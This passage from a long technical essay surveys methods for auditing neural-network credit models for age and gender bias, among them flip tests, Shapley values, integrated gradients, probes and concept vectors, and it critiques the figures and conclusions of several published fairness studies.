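Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained a network with five hidden layers on German Credit. Its acceptance rates differed by 3.1 points between men and women, and by 9.5 points between people over 30 and everyone else. When they divided the borrowers into four groups by both age and gender, the largest gap between any two groups was 13.3 points.

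Measuring age and gender together can reveal gaps that separate measures miss. Suppose a model accepts 50% of young women, 70% of young men, 70% of older women and 50% of older men. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both have an acceptance rate of 60%, and so do young and older people. An auditor who checks age and gender separately will find no gap, even though the acceptance rate for young women is 20 percentage points lower than for young men.

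But Zhang and Sun's 13.3 points doesn't show that their network had such a problem. The acceptance rate for all women is an average of the rates for young and older women, so the largest gap between combined groups can never be smaller than the gap for either attribute alone. Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. Zhang and Sun describe a dataset of 600 loans, with 30% held back for testing. If they measured the gaps on those 180 loans, the groups averaged about 45 people, and a 13-point difference would not be unusual. The network was also right only 63.3% of the time, less often than a model that accepted everyone in the full dataset.

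Kim and colleagues studied 129,457 microloans from a Spanish lender, enough to examine small groups properly. Women repaid 65% of the time and men 64%, while people under 25 repaid 64% of the time and older people 65%. A good model would therefore be expected to treat these groups almost equally. Among young single parents, the repayment rate was only 52%. They used XGBoost rather than a neural network, and found that a model can look fair for each attribute separately while disparities grow in groups that combine attributes.

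*Practical bias correction in neural networks* (2022) reports that adjusting a network's outputs after training it on the Taiwanese data eliminated both the measured age bias and the measured gender bias without reducing accuracy. The network might still fail other measures, because definitions of fairness can conflict.

### False alarms in the Romanian credit registry

The largest of these studies, *Trusting Deep Learning Networks for Credit Default Predictions under Imbalanced Data* (Alupoaiei, Neagu and Negrea, 2025), used 873,996 consumer and mortgage loans from Romania's credit registry, of which 1.78% defaulted. The network had four hidden layers, with 512, 256, 128 and 64 units, and five inputs, which included age but not gender. It flagged the riskiest 1.78% of borrowers as likely defaulters. The researchers then examined the false alarms, the borrowers it flagged who did not default,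 and concluded that the network was not biased against women.

I think their own numbers point the other way.

 Women made up 53.31% of the false alarms and men 46.69%, and the paper reports the ratio of these shares, 1.14, as its measure of disparate impact. But women were only 44.74% of the borrowers in the training data. If the test data had the same mix, women's rate of false alarms relative to men's was

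(53.31 / 44.74) / (46.69 / 55.26) ≈ 1.41

A woman who repaid was about 40% more likely than a man who repaid to get a false alarm. The researchers' slides show a similar gap for borrowers with a typical debt burden, with false-alarm probabilities of 1.98 for women and 1.39 for men, apparently in percent.

Their case that the model is unbiased rests mainly on a different comparison. They argue that people with equal risks should be treated equally, and they measure risk by the share of income that goes on debt payments. This share had a similar distribution among the women and the men who got false alarms. But that comparison cannot detect a difference in how often false alarms occur. Suppose a lender flagged one woman in ten and one man in a hundred, all at random. If women and men had similar debt burdens overall, the flagged women and flagged men would too, and the lender would pass. They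 also treat a p-value of 0.03 from one of the statistical tests as a pass at the 5% level, although a value below 0.05 is a failure.

Based on the slides' figures, about 98.0% of the women who repaid and 98.6% of the men who repaid were not wrongly flagged. The equal-opportunity gap is therefore 0.6 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms. How much this matters depends on what the lender does with the people the network flags.

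### How conditioning can reverse a gap

Comparing only similar applicants can shrink a gap, as it did for the Taiwanese models. It can also reverse one, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this made-up example, women apply mostly for large loans and men mostly for small ones:

| Loan size | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Small | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
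| All loans | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Women are approved 8 percentage points less often than men overall, but 10 points more often when men and women applying for loans of the same size are compared. The overall gap exists because women apply for more of the large loans, which are harder to get.

The comparison within each loan size better shows how the model treats women, unless the lender's staff steer women towards large loans. In that case, the comparison would hide part of the problem, as with the loan terms in German Credit.

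Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, looked for the paradox in 157,269 mortgage applications from New York. They measured how much of a model's predictions came from the applicant's race. For a random forest, race accounted for 3% across all loans, 1% for small loans and 91% for large ones. The difference between small and large loans is not a reversal like the one in the table, because these shares don't show whom the model favoured. Giudici and Neelakantan trained a new model for each half of the data, so the three figures come from three different models.

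Conditioning can also hurt the group the auditor wants to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving history. Conditional parity would require equal prices, so women would pay too much for their risk. The same would be true in lending if women repaid more often than men with the same finances.

### What a threshold hides

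Most of these measures use only the final decision. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) points out that they therefore assess the model together with the lender's threshold.

These measures also ignore how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and a model gives 0.95 to men who go on to repay and 0.76 to women who do. It accepts all of them, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But if the lender sets interest rates by score, the women will pay more. If rejected men score 0.74 and rejected women score 0.50, the women must raise their scores much more to get a loan. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy statistical parity while requiring far more improvement from one group.

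Comparing average scores would reveal both gaps. Atif and Giudici instead compare errors, where an error is the distance between a score and the actual outcome. In the example above, the error for borrowers who repaid is 0.05 for men and 0.24 for women.

They tried this on 5,000 simulated applicants, about 10% of whom belonged to a minority group. They added random noise to the minority's scores, making them less reliable without pushing them in a particular direction. For a neural network, the minority's average error rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Their test, which shuffles the group labels to estimate how large a difference chance would produce, detected the change, and its p-value fell from 0.79 to 0.0005. But their summary measure of fairness, on which 1 is best, improved from 0.60 to 0.80, which they attribute to the unequal group sizes. An auditor with few young applicants should therefore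 rely on the test rather than the summary measure.

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

As with Models A and B, a gap alone is not enough to tell whether a model uses gender. In a real example from Hurlin and colleagues, the p-value for statistical parity was 0.0041 for a network with gender as an input and 0.0067 for one without it, so the result was nearly the same. The network without gender may have relied on proxies, or it may have memorised outcomes that already contained a gap, since the recorded outcomes themselves fail the same test.

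The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous. Navya and colleagues tested twelve versions of their models on the Taiwanese data, and all of them passed the standard group measures, with acceptance ratios near 1 and gaps near 0. But some other variables affected the predictions differently for women and men, and such effects can cancel out in a group average. A flip test is needed to determine whether gender itself changes a score.

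## Measuring influence by changing the inputs

The flip test changes one applicant's recorded gender. Other methods extend this idea to age, to whole groups of applicants, and to several inputs at once, without using the network's weights. Most need a sample of real applications, and permutation importance needs repayment records too.

### Flipping the recorded gender

The result of a flip test is

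d = f(woman, x) − f(man, x)

where f is the model and x is everything else in the application. A negative d means that being recorded as a woman moves the score towards bad credit. Model A gives −0.12 for every applicant. Model B, which penalises part-time work instead of gender, gives 0.

Because the sign of d can vary between applicants, the auditor needs its mean absolute value as well as its mean. Counting changed decisions is also useful, but the count depends on the decision threshold.

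Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, shows why the distance to the threshold matters. Barach tested the share of a score's explanation that came from protected attributes as a measure of bias. On American census data, this share was worse than guessing at identifying the decisions that flipped (an AUC of 0.265), because someone far below the threshold stays rejected even if the share is large. The size of the score change did much better (0.963), but the comparison favored it because Barach used the same change to define the flips.

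When changing gender, the auditor also has to change every input that encodes it and avoid changing other attributes. Networks often receive gender as two inputs, "woman" and "man", each 0 or 1, and changing only one creates an applicant coded as both or neither. In German Credit, changing the personal-status code can change marital status as well as sex.

A flip test cannot detect proxies. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) addresses this by pairing each woman with a similar man, choosing pairs to minimize the total difference within pairs. In an example with 100 women and 100 men scored by Model B, 50 women and 10 men work part-time, so 40 part-time women are paired with full-time men. At a threshold of 0.70, the model rejects those 40 women and accepts their matches, and in no pair does it reject the man and accept the woman.

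The net share of women who do worse than their partners always equals the gap in acceptance rates, here 40 points. Pairing also shows who those women are and how they differ from their partners. It can reveal two large groups of women, one favoured and one disadvantaged, that cancel out in the overall rate. But the results depend on how the auditor measures similarity, and Black and colleagues do not claim that a difference within a pair proves that gender caused it.

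Two methods search for changes to an applicant's data that would reverse a decision. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) looks for the nearest input at which a network's decision changes, and can require that input to keep the applicant's gender or change it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting* (2023), designed for models that don't take gender as an input, alters a rejected applicant's data until the model approves the loan, then checks whether a separate classifier's prediction of the applicant's gender has changed. If the changes that get rejected women approved often make the classifier predict that they are men, the model probably relies on proxies for gender.

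### Tracing the score across ages

Age has no single opposite value, so the auditor scores one application at many ages, such as every year from 18 to 75, and plots the results. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) calls this plot an individual conditional expectation curve. If an applicant scores 0.62 at age 25, 0.74 at 45 and 0.70 at 70, moving from 25 to 45 raises the score by 0.12 and moving from 45 to 70 lowers it by 0.04. Whether a change in age moves the score towards good or bad credit therefore depends on which two ages the auditor compares.

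Averaging the curves of N applicants gives the partial dependence curve:

PD(a) = (1/N) × Σ f(a, xᵢ)

Here a is the age given to everyone, and xᵢ is the rest of applicant i's data. The height of the curve at 25 is the average score if every applicant's age were recorded as 25.

Age can affect credit scores even when the average curve is flat. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an input raised the outcome for about half and lowered it for the rest. The average curve was almost flat, even though the individual curves clearly sloped up or down. The same could happen in lending if a higher recorded age raised the scores of full-time workers and lowered those of part-time workers.

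They found a milder version in data on Boston house prices. The average curve for building age was nearly flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall elsewhere. To make such differences easier to see, they subtracted from each curve its value at a common starting age, so that all the curves began at zero. An auditor can also colour the curves by another variable, such as employment status.

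### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The auditor shuffles the gender column among the applicants, leaves every other column alone, and scores everyone again. The formula in Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features*, adds up the increase in error:

importance = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(shuffled xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

In this formula, yᵢ is the recorded outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between score and outcome. Dividing by the number of applicants gives an average.

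Shuffling gender in Model A's data changes the recorded gender of about 48% of applicants (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and moves each of their scores by 0.12. If the original scores were accurate, the average squared error rises by 0.48 × 0.12² = 0.0069. An accurate model that instead added 0.12 for women would have the same increase in error, so the increase does not show whether being recorded as a woman raises or lowers an applicant's score.

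Permutation importance can also miss an unjustified penalty. Suppose women and men repay equally often, so Model A's 12-point penalty for women is a mistake. Shuffling the gender column then replaces one set of uninformative penalties with another, so the expected error does not change and permutation importance is zero. If women repaid more often than men, it would be negative, because shuffling would make the model more accurate. The measure helps a lender estimate how much accuracy it would lose without an input, but it is a poor test of how a model treats women.

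### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, also replace an input with random draws, but they let the auditor choose what to measure:

influence = Q(real data) − Q(data with the input redrawn)

Q can be one person's chance of acceptance, a group's acceptance rate, or the gap between two groups. For Model A with a threshold of 0.70, the women's acceptance rate is 0. Redrawing gender from the whole population records 60% of the women as men, and the model accepts them. Gender's influence on women's acceptance is therefore 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, where the minus sign means that gender lowers their acceptance rate. The average share of decisions that change is 0.48, but this measure has no sign. The influence on the gap is +1, because redrawing gender removes a gap of 100 percentage points.

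For Model B, gender's influence is 0 on all three measures. Redrawing part-time work raises women's acceptance rate from 50% to 74% and eliminates the 40-point gap, which shows that part-time work is the proxy for gender.

Datta and colleagues tested this on four types of model that used census data to predict whether someone had a high income. None of the models were neural networks. When gender was an input, redrawing it changed between 1.2% and 4.4% of the predictions, depending on the model. When it was not an input, its influence was necessarily zero, but the disparity between men and women remained, rising for two of the model types and falling for the other two. In a model that used gender, marital status contributed more to the disparity than gender did.

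In one analysis, every input taken alone had zero influence for more than half of the 19,537 people. The model could still have used those inputs in combination. For example, if a model accepts only older people with high incomes, it will still reject a young applicant with a low income if only their age or only their income is changed, but it will accept them if both are. Measuring such effects requires changing several inputs together.

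### Shapley values, worked through

Shapley values divide the credit for one prediction among all its inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a payoff among players who had earned it together. For a credit score, the auditor starts with the average score, reveals the applicant's data one input at a time, and records how much the expected score moves at each step. Because each step can depend on what is already known, the auditor averages over every possible order. With M inputs, the value of input i is

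φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers all M! orders, S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known.

Under Model B, a part-time woman's score is 0.50. Since 26% of all applicants work part-time, the average score is 0.80 − (0.26 × 0.30) = 0.722. The two values must therefore add up to 0.50 − 0.722 = −0.222.

To calculate v(S), the auditor has to fill in the unknown inputs. They can be drawn independently, from all applicants, or conditionally, only from applicants who match the known inputs. The choice matters when gender is known but employment is not. Independent draws make 26% of the hypothetical women part-time workers, while conditional draws make 50% part-time workers, the same share as among the real women.

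| What is known | Expected score, independent draws | Expected score, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Woman | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| Part-time | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Woman and part-time | 0.500 | 0.500 |

There are only two orders. With independent draws, revealing gender never changes the expected score, so gender gets 0 and part-time work gets −0.222. With conditional draws:

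- If gender comes first, it moves the expected score from 0.722 to 0.650 (−0.072), and part-time work then moves it to 0.500 (−0.150).
- If part-time work comes first, it moves the expected score from 0.722 to 0.500 (−0.222), and gender then adds nothing.

The averages are −0.036 for gender and −0.186 for part-time work. A negative value means the input moves this applicant towards bad credit, relative to the average applicant.

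Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software normally estimates the values from a random sample of orders. The table below gives each method's result for gender under both models. The two Shapley rows again refer to a part-time woman.

| Method | What goes in, besides the model | Sign towards good or bad credit? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | One application | Yes | −0.12 | 0 |
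| Permutation importance (squared error) | Applications with outcomes | No | 0.0069 | 0 |
| Influence on women's acceptance, threshold 0.70 | Applications | Yes | −0.60 | 0 |
| Share of decisions changed, threshold 0.70 | Applications | No | 0.48 | 0 |
| Shapley value, independent draws | One application and a sample of others | Yes | −0.072 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional draws | One application and a sample large enough to show how inputs are related | Yes | −0.050 | −0.036 |

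### Which Shapley values should an audit use?

Researchers disagree about whether to draw the missing inputs independently or conditionally. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the independent version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". SHAP, developed by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, is the best-known method for calculating Shapley values for machine-learning models. The original SHAP paper defined the values conditionally but approximated them with independent draws, so an audit that reports "SHAP values" should state which version it used.

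Critics of the conditional version object that it assigns influence to inputs the model never uses, such as the −0.036 it gives gender under Model B. They think an unused input should get exactly zero. Critics of the independent version object that it has the model score combinations of inputs that could not occur in reality. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who see this conflict as a fundamental problem with using Shapley values to explain models at all.

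They say the choice depends on the purpose. They call the independent version "true to the model" because it describes the formula the lender uses, and the conditional version "true to the data" because it also reflects how the inputs are related. They favour the independent version for explaining loan decisions and the conditional version for scientific work, such as finding genes that affect how patients respond to a drug.

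To test this for credit, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the independent ranking.

This result was close to guaranteed. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the independent Shapley value is

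φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight on input i and μᵢ is the input's average. That is exactly how much the log odds change when the input is set to its average. The experiment therefore shows that the independent version predicts the effect of changing the model's inputs, which is what it is designed to do. It does not show that this is the right question for an audit, and the formula does not hold for a neural network whose inputs interact.

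For direct influence, the independent version is clearly better, because it gives zero to any input that the network ignores. But the conditional version can assign influence to a protected attribute that the lender left out of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the conditional version still gave that variable some importance because it was correlated with other inputs. They suggest using this to look for hidden dependence on a protected attribute, but note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

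However, a conditional value does not show how gender affected the score. For a part-time woman, the conditional value of gender is −0.050 under Model A, which uses only gender, and −0.036 under Model B, which ignores it. An auditor who saw only those two numbers could easily conclude that the models use gender similarly.

The conditional value also doesn't give the size of the indirect influence. Under Model B, gender's value is −0.036 for every woman and +0.024 for every man, a difference of 6 points. The actual gap is 12 points, and the other half is assigned to part-time work. If the auditor included a second, identical column for part-time work, gender would come first in only a third of the orders, and its value for women would shrink to −0.024 without any change in the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that rankings of strongly correlated inputs can change when a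 lender retrains the model.

Calculating both versions for the same applicants is more informative than calculating either alone. If the value is near zero with independent draws but clearly negative with conditional draws, this suggests that gender affects the score only through proxies. The auditor would then need another way to measure the size of that effect.

### Choosing a baseline

A Shapley value depends on whom the auditor compares the applicant with. Under Model A, the flip test gives −0.12, but the independent Shapley value of being a woman is −0.072, because 40% of the comparison group are women. If 90% of applicants were women, each woman would get −0.012 and each man +0.108. The difference between women's and men's values would still be 0.12, so an auditor should report that difference as well as the values for women.

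Comparing every woman only with men instead gives −0.12 whatever the mix of applicants. Barach recommends a baseline of this kind, which gives everyone the protected attributes of the favoured group. Barach argues that comparing people with the average could make a model appear biased even if it ignored those attributes. This is mistaken, because changing an input the model ignores leaves the score the same under any baseline.

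Barach's results also look inconsistent with the recommended baseline, which sets every attribute to its favoured value. If a model favours certain groups, people should not score higher than they would with those values. But in the census data, the average shift is +7.5 points for the favoured group and −8.0 for the disadvantaged group. These shifts look more like differences from the average.

The baseline can also change which input appears to matter most. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently missed payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the missed payments were the largest reason for the lower score. When they used the same model but compared the applicant with successful applicants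 who had similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average, the largest reason was credit use.

An auditor must also decide whether to average probabilities or log odds (z, the sum inside the logistic function). Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a z that is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average z is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The probabilities for 0 and 4 are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Shapley values calculated on the two scales can therefore differ by more than a change of units.

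For age, the auditor has to choose a reference age or a set of reference applicants. Being 22 might have little effect on an applicant's score compared with being 28, but a large effect compared with being 45. Reporting a few comparisons chosen in advance is safer than relying on the average age in the available sample.

### Comparing explanations between groups

Shapley values describe one applicant at a time, but auditors can also compare them between groups. Under Model B, the independent value of employment status averages −0.072 for women and +0.048 for men. This difference equals the 12-point gap, so the comparison correctly attributes the whole gap to part-time work.

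Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, developed a statistical test that divides a gap between groups among the inputs. Each input's contribution has a sign that shows whether it widens or narrows the gap, and the test checks whether that contribution could be due to chance. They repeated the test with five rules for dividing the gap, including the Shapley value. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours penalised women in census data about income, while marital status penalised men.

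*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes a different method, the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor calculates the Shapley values of the model's inputs for every applicant, then trains a second model to predict gender from those values alone. If the second model does better than chance, the values differ between women and men. For Model B, the second model would have an AUC of 0.70, because women have the negative value for part-time work more often. If Model B ignored part-time work, every value would be zero and the AUC would be 0.50, even though part-time work would still be related to gender.

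The inspector can detect differences that cancel out in the scores. The model that adds 0.12 for women and subtracts 0.30 for part-time work gives women and men the same average score, but its explanations still reveal gender. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, says that beating chance proves that a model treats groups differently. This is true only if treating groups differently includes indirect influence. Model B gives a part-time woman and a part-time man the same score and, with independent draws, the same explanation, but it still fails the test because more women work part-time.

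### Applicants who could not exist

Flip tests and curves for age, permutation importance, Quantitative Input Influence, and Shapley values with independent draws can all create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A network will score any of them, but nothing in its training ensures that those scores are sensible.

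*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One model uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses both. All three make nearly the same predictions for real applicants. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test unusual people, such as a young person with a high income, but training provides the least guidance on what the model should do in those cases.

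They also prove that models with similar accuracy on real applicants can differ widely in measured influence. Suppose that 40% of an auditor's changes turn an ordinary application into a rare kind that makes up at most 1% of real applications. Then for any model in which age has no measured influence, there is another that makes the same decision for at least 99% of real applicants but changes its decision in at least 20% of the tests. A lender could end up with either model without noticing a difference in accuracy.

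Hooker and Mentch show how this distorts rankings of inputs. They simulated data with ten inputs with known true weights, then trained networks with 20 hidden units. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above three others with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. For linear models, it still ranked the inputs correctly. The individual curves for the correlated inputs also varied a lot between networks, so an age curve is least reliable outside the range of realistic ages.

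The simplest way to avoid impossible applicants is to draw each age curve only over ages that fit the rest of the application. Someone with 30 years of employment might have a curve from 46 to 75. Accumulated local effects, a method that Borgonovo and colleagues build on, uses small steps instead. The auditor takes applicants aged 24 to 26, scores each of them as 24 and as 26, and averages the differences. Repeating this for each age band and adding up the results gives a curve from young to old without scoring a 50-year-old as 20. But each step uses different people, so the total change from 20 to 50 does not describe any one applicant.

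Another option is to change related inputs together. Sudjianto and Burakov always replace a borrower's balance, credit limit and rate of credit use as a set, because the first two determine the third. An auditor could do the same with age, length of employment and length of credit history, but the result would combine the direct influence of age with the influence of its proxies.

Conditional draws involve a similar compromise. If the auditor draws a new age only from people with the same employment and credit history, the altered applicants are more realistic, but their ages barely change. The test then measures only the influence of what age adds to the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a refinement that provably preserves the relationships between inputs if they follow a statistical pattern called a Gaussian copula. That assumption suits a continuous variable such as age better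 than a two-valued one such as gender.

Sen and colleagues instead propose changing the model by adding unusual cases to the training data, with an expert supplying the right answers, and retraining it. In their tests, another model stood in for the expert. The retrained models came to use the inputs more like that model did, and were no less accurate on ordinary cases. This could work for a young applicant with a high income. But there is no right answer for a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the lender's model.

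The problem is smaller for gender, because most credit data could belong to either a man or a woman. A flip test for gender therefore usually needs no correction, but researchers who run one for age should state which ages they considered plausible for each applicant.

### Two flip tables for German Credit

In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, Matloff (2022) examines both gender and age in the German Credit data by training one model on each group and applying it to the other group's applicants. For gender, the results estimate how often women would have good credit if the patterns found among men applied to them, and vice versa. These comparisons look like flip tests, but because they use two models, they do not measure how a single model would respond to a change in recorded gender.

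The labels in the published gender table appear to be reversed. When a group's own model scores that group, the average should equal the group's recorded rate of good credit. Matloff lists 0.72 for women and 0.65 for men, but under the traditional coding, 64.8% of the people coded as women and 72.3% of those coded as men had good credit. Swapping the labels makes the two figures match the data, as in this corrected table. Each cell gives the logistic regression result, then the random forest result.

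| Applicants | Men's model | Women's model |
|---|---|---|
| Coded as men | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Coded as women | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

With the labels corrected, the table is evidence of possible bias against women, not against men as Matloff suggests. People coded as women would have good credit 5 to 7 percentage points more often under the men's model, and people coded as men 6 to 8 points less often under the women's model. The other variables in the data therefore explain little of the 7.5-point gap between the two groups.

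Even the corrected table is weak evidence about gender, because German Credit does not reliably record it. Matloff gives no margins of error for these figures. The standard error of the original 7.5-point gap is about 3 points, so differences of 5 to 8 points are fairly uncertain.

The age table uses random forests and has no such labelling problem.

| Applicants' age | Model for 19–37 | Model for 38–56 | Model for 57–75 |
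|---|---|---|---|
| 19–37 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 38–56 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 57–75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Matloff sees a possible slight bias in favour of middle-aged borrowers. This fits the 7 points the youngest group would gain under the middle group's model, but the middle group would lose only 1 point under the youngest group's model. If being young lowered everyone's chances by a fixed amount, the two changes would be about the same size. The effect of age may depend on the borrower's other characteristics, or the difference may be noise. The age bands are also too wide to isolate the riskier borrowers aged 25 or under.

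## Reading the network's gradients and inner layers

An auditor who has the network's weights can also compute gradients and look for age and gender in the hidden layers. Searching the hidden layers is most useful when an application has no gender field to change, for example when a lender scores free text.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to age is the slope of the score at the applicant's current age. Software computes it by backpropagation, the same procedure that adjusts the weights during training. For a network that ends in the logistic function,

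∂p/∂age = p × (1 − p) × ∂z/∂age

Suppose z falls by 0.05 for every year an applicant is below 30 and does not depend on age above that. A 25-year-old who scores 0.80 has an age gradient of 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.008, so being a year older would raise the score by about 0.008. A 45-year-old has a gradient of zero, which is correct for turning 46 but does not show that the same person would score lower at 22.

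Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline applicant x′ to the real applicant x. The integrated gradient of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. Take a 22-year-old and a baseline who is 45 but otherwise identical, and measure z instead of the score. The gradient is zero for the first 15 years of the path and 0.05 for the last 8, so the integrated gradient is −8 × 0.05 = −0.40, which is exactly the difference in z. Multiplying the 22-year-old's own gradient by the 23-year difference would give −1.15, nearly three times too much.

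The integrated gradients of all the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), attributions computed along other paths also add up to this total, so there is more than one way to divide it among the inputs.

The straight path splits an interaction's effect equally between the inputs involved, which can mislead an auditor who wants to measure direct influence. The hidden unit described earlier responds only to part-time workers under 25. Suppose it lowers z by 0.6 and the baseline is a full-time worker over 25. The unit outputs zero for the first half of the path and then responds equally to both inputs, so each is assigned −0.3. Yet changing only the "under 25" input would raise z by the full 0.6.

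Gradients suit gender less well, because a yes-or-no input can't change by a small amount. The gradient describes what would happen if "woman" went from 1 to 0.99, a value that no applicant in the training data has. Two networks can therefore give every real applicant the same score but have different gradients. Suppose a network subtracts 0.24 × max(0, woman − 0.5) from the score. This lowers the score by 0.12 for women and by nothing for men, as in Model A. But the network's gradient is −0.24 for women and 0 for men, while Model A's is −0.12 for everyone.

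Integrated gradients give the right answer here if the baseline is a man with otherwise identical data. By completeness, the result then equals that of the flip test, −0.12, but takes more computation. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with an all-zero baseline, inputs at or near zero get almost no attribution. Gender would therefore never appear to affect the scores of whichever gender the lender codes as 0. An all-zero baseline is natural for images, where it represents a black picture, but in unscaled credit data it would represent an applicant with an age and income of zero.

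An auditor without access to the network's weights can approximate a gradient by scoring the same applicant at age 25 and again at 25.1, but has no similar way to examine the hidden layers.

### Finding gender or age in a hidden layer

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for gender, the auditor runs applicants through the network, records the activations in one hidden layer (150 of them in the *PDx* design), and trains a logistic regression to predict gender from them. Testing the probe on other applicants shows how much information about gender a weighted sum can extract from the layer. For age, the auditor can use a linear regression or predict whether an applicant is under 25.

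A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. If a hidden unit copied the gender input but its weights into the next layer were all zero, the probe would recover gender perfectly and the flip test would give zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers don't use. Even before training, with random weights, a layer of 150 units will usually preserve most of the network's inputs.

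A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property from the intended one. In a network that works like Model B, the hidden layer has to encode part-time work. From that alone, a probe for gender would reach an AUC of 0.70, even though the network never receives gender. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the general difficulty that a probe may have learned a property that was merely correlated with the intended one in its training data.

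The auditor should therefore compare the probe with a classifier that predicts gender directly from the application. Navya and colleagues reconstructed gender in the Taiwanese data with an AUC of 0.65. If a probe on a hidden layer gives about the same result, the network has only passed on information already in the inputs. No layer can hold more information about gender than the inputs do, although it can make that information easier to extract.

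A probe's failure to predict gender is also ambiguous, since the layer may encode gender in a form the probe cannot detect. A more complex probe would miss less, but Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that such a probe may infer features the network itself does not use.

For these reasons, Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, recommended first finding out whether the network has learned a protected attribute, then measuring how much its predictions depend on that attribute. The second stage requires a method that connects the hidden layer to the score.

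### Concept vectors

The best-known such method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They developed it for images, with examples such as whether stripes make a network more likely to see a zebra. For credit and the property "under 25", it would work like this:

1. Collect applications from people under 25 and a random set of other applications.
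2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the under-25s, is the concept vector v.
4. For each applicant, calculate how the good-credit output changes as the activations move a little way along v.

The fourth step is a gradient, taken in the hidden layer instead of the inputs:

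S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the applicant's activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into z. The TCAV score is the share of applicants with a positive S:

TCAV = (good-credit applicants with S(x) > 0) / (all good-credit applicants)

A score of 0.1 would mean that moving towards "under 25" lowers the output for 90% of the applicants with good credit. A score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent direction.

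Any two sets of examples produce a vector, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to account for multiple tests.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A network that subtracted a thousandth of a point from every woman's score would have a TCAV score of 0 for "woman", the same as Model A. An auditor should also report the average of S(x).

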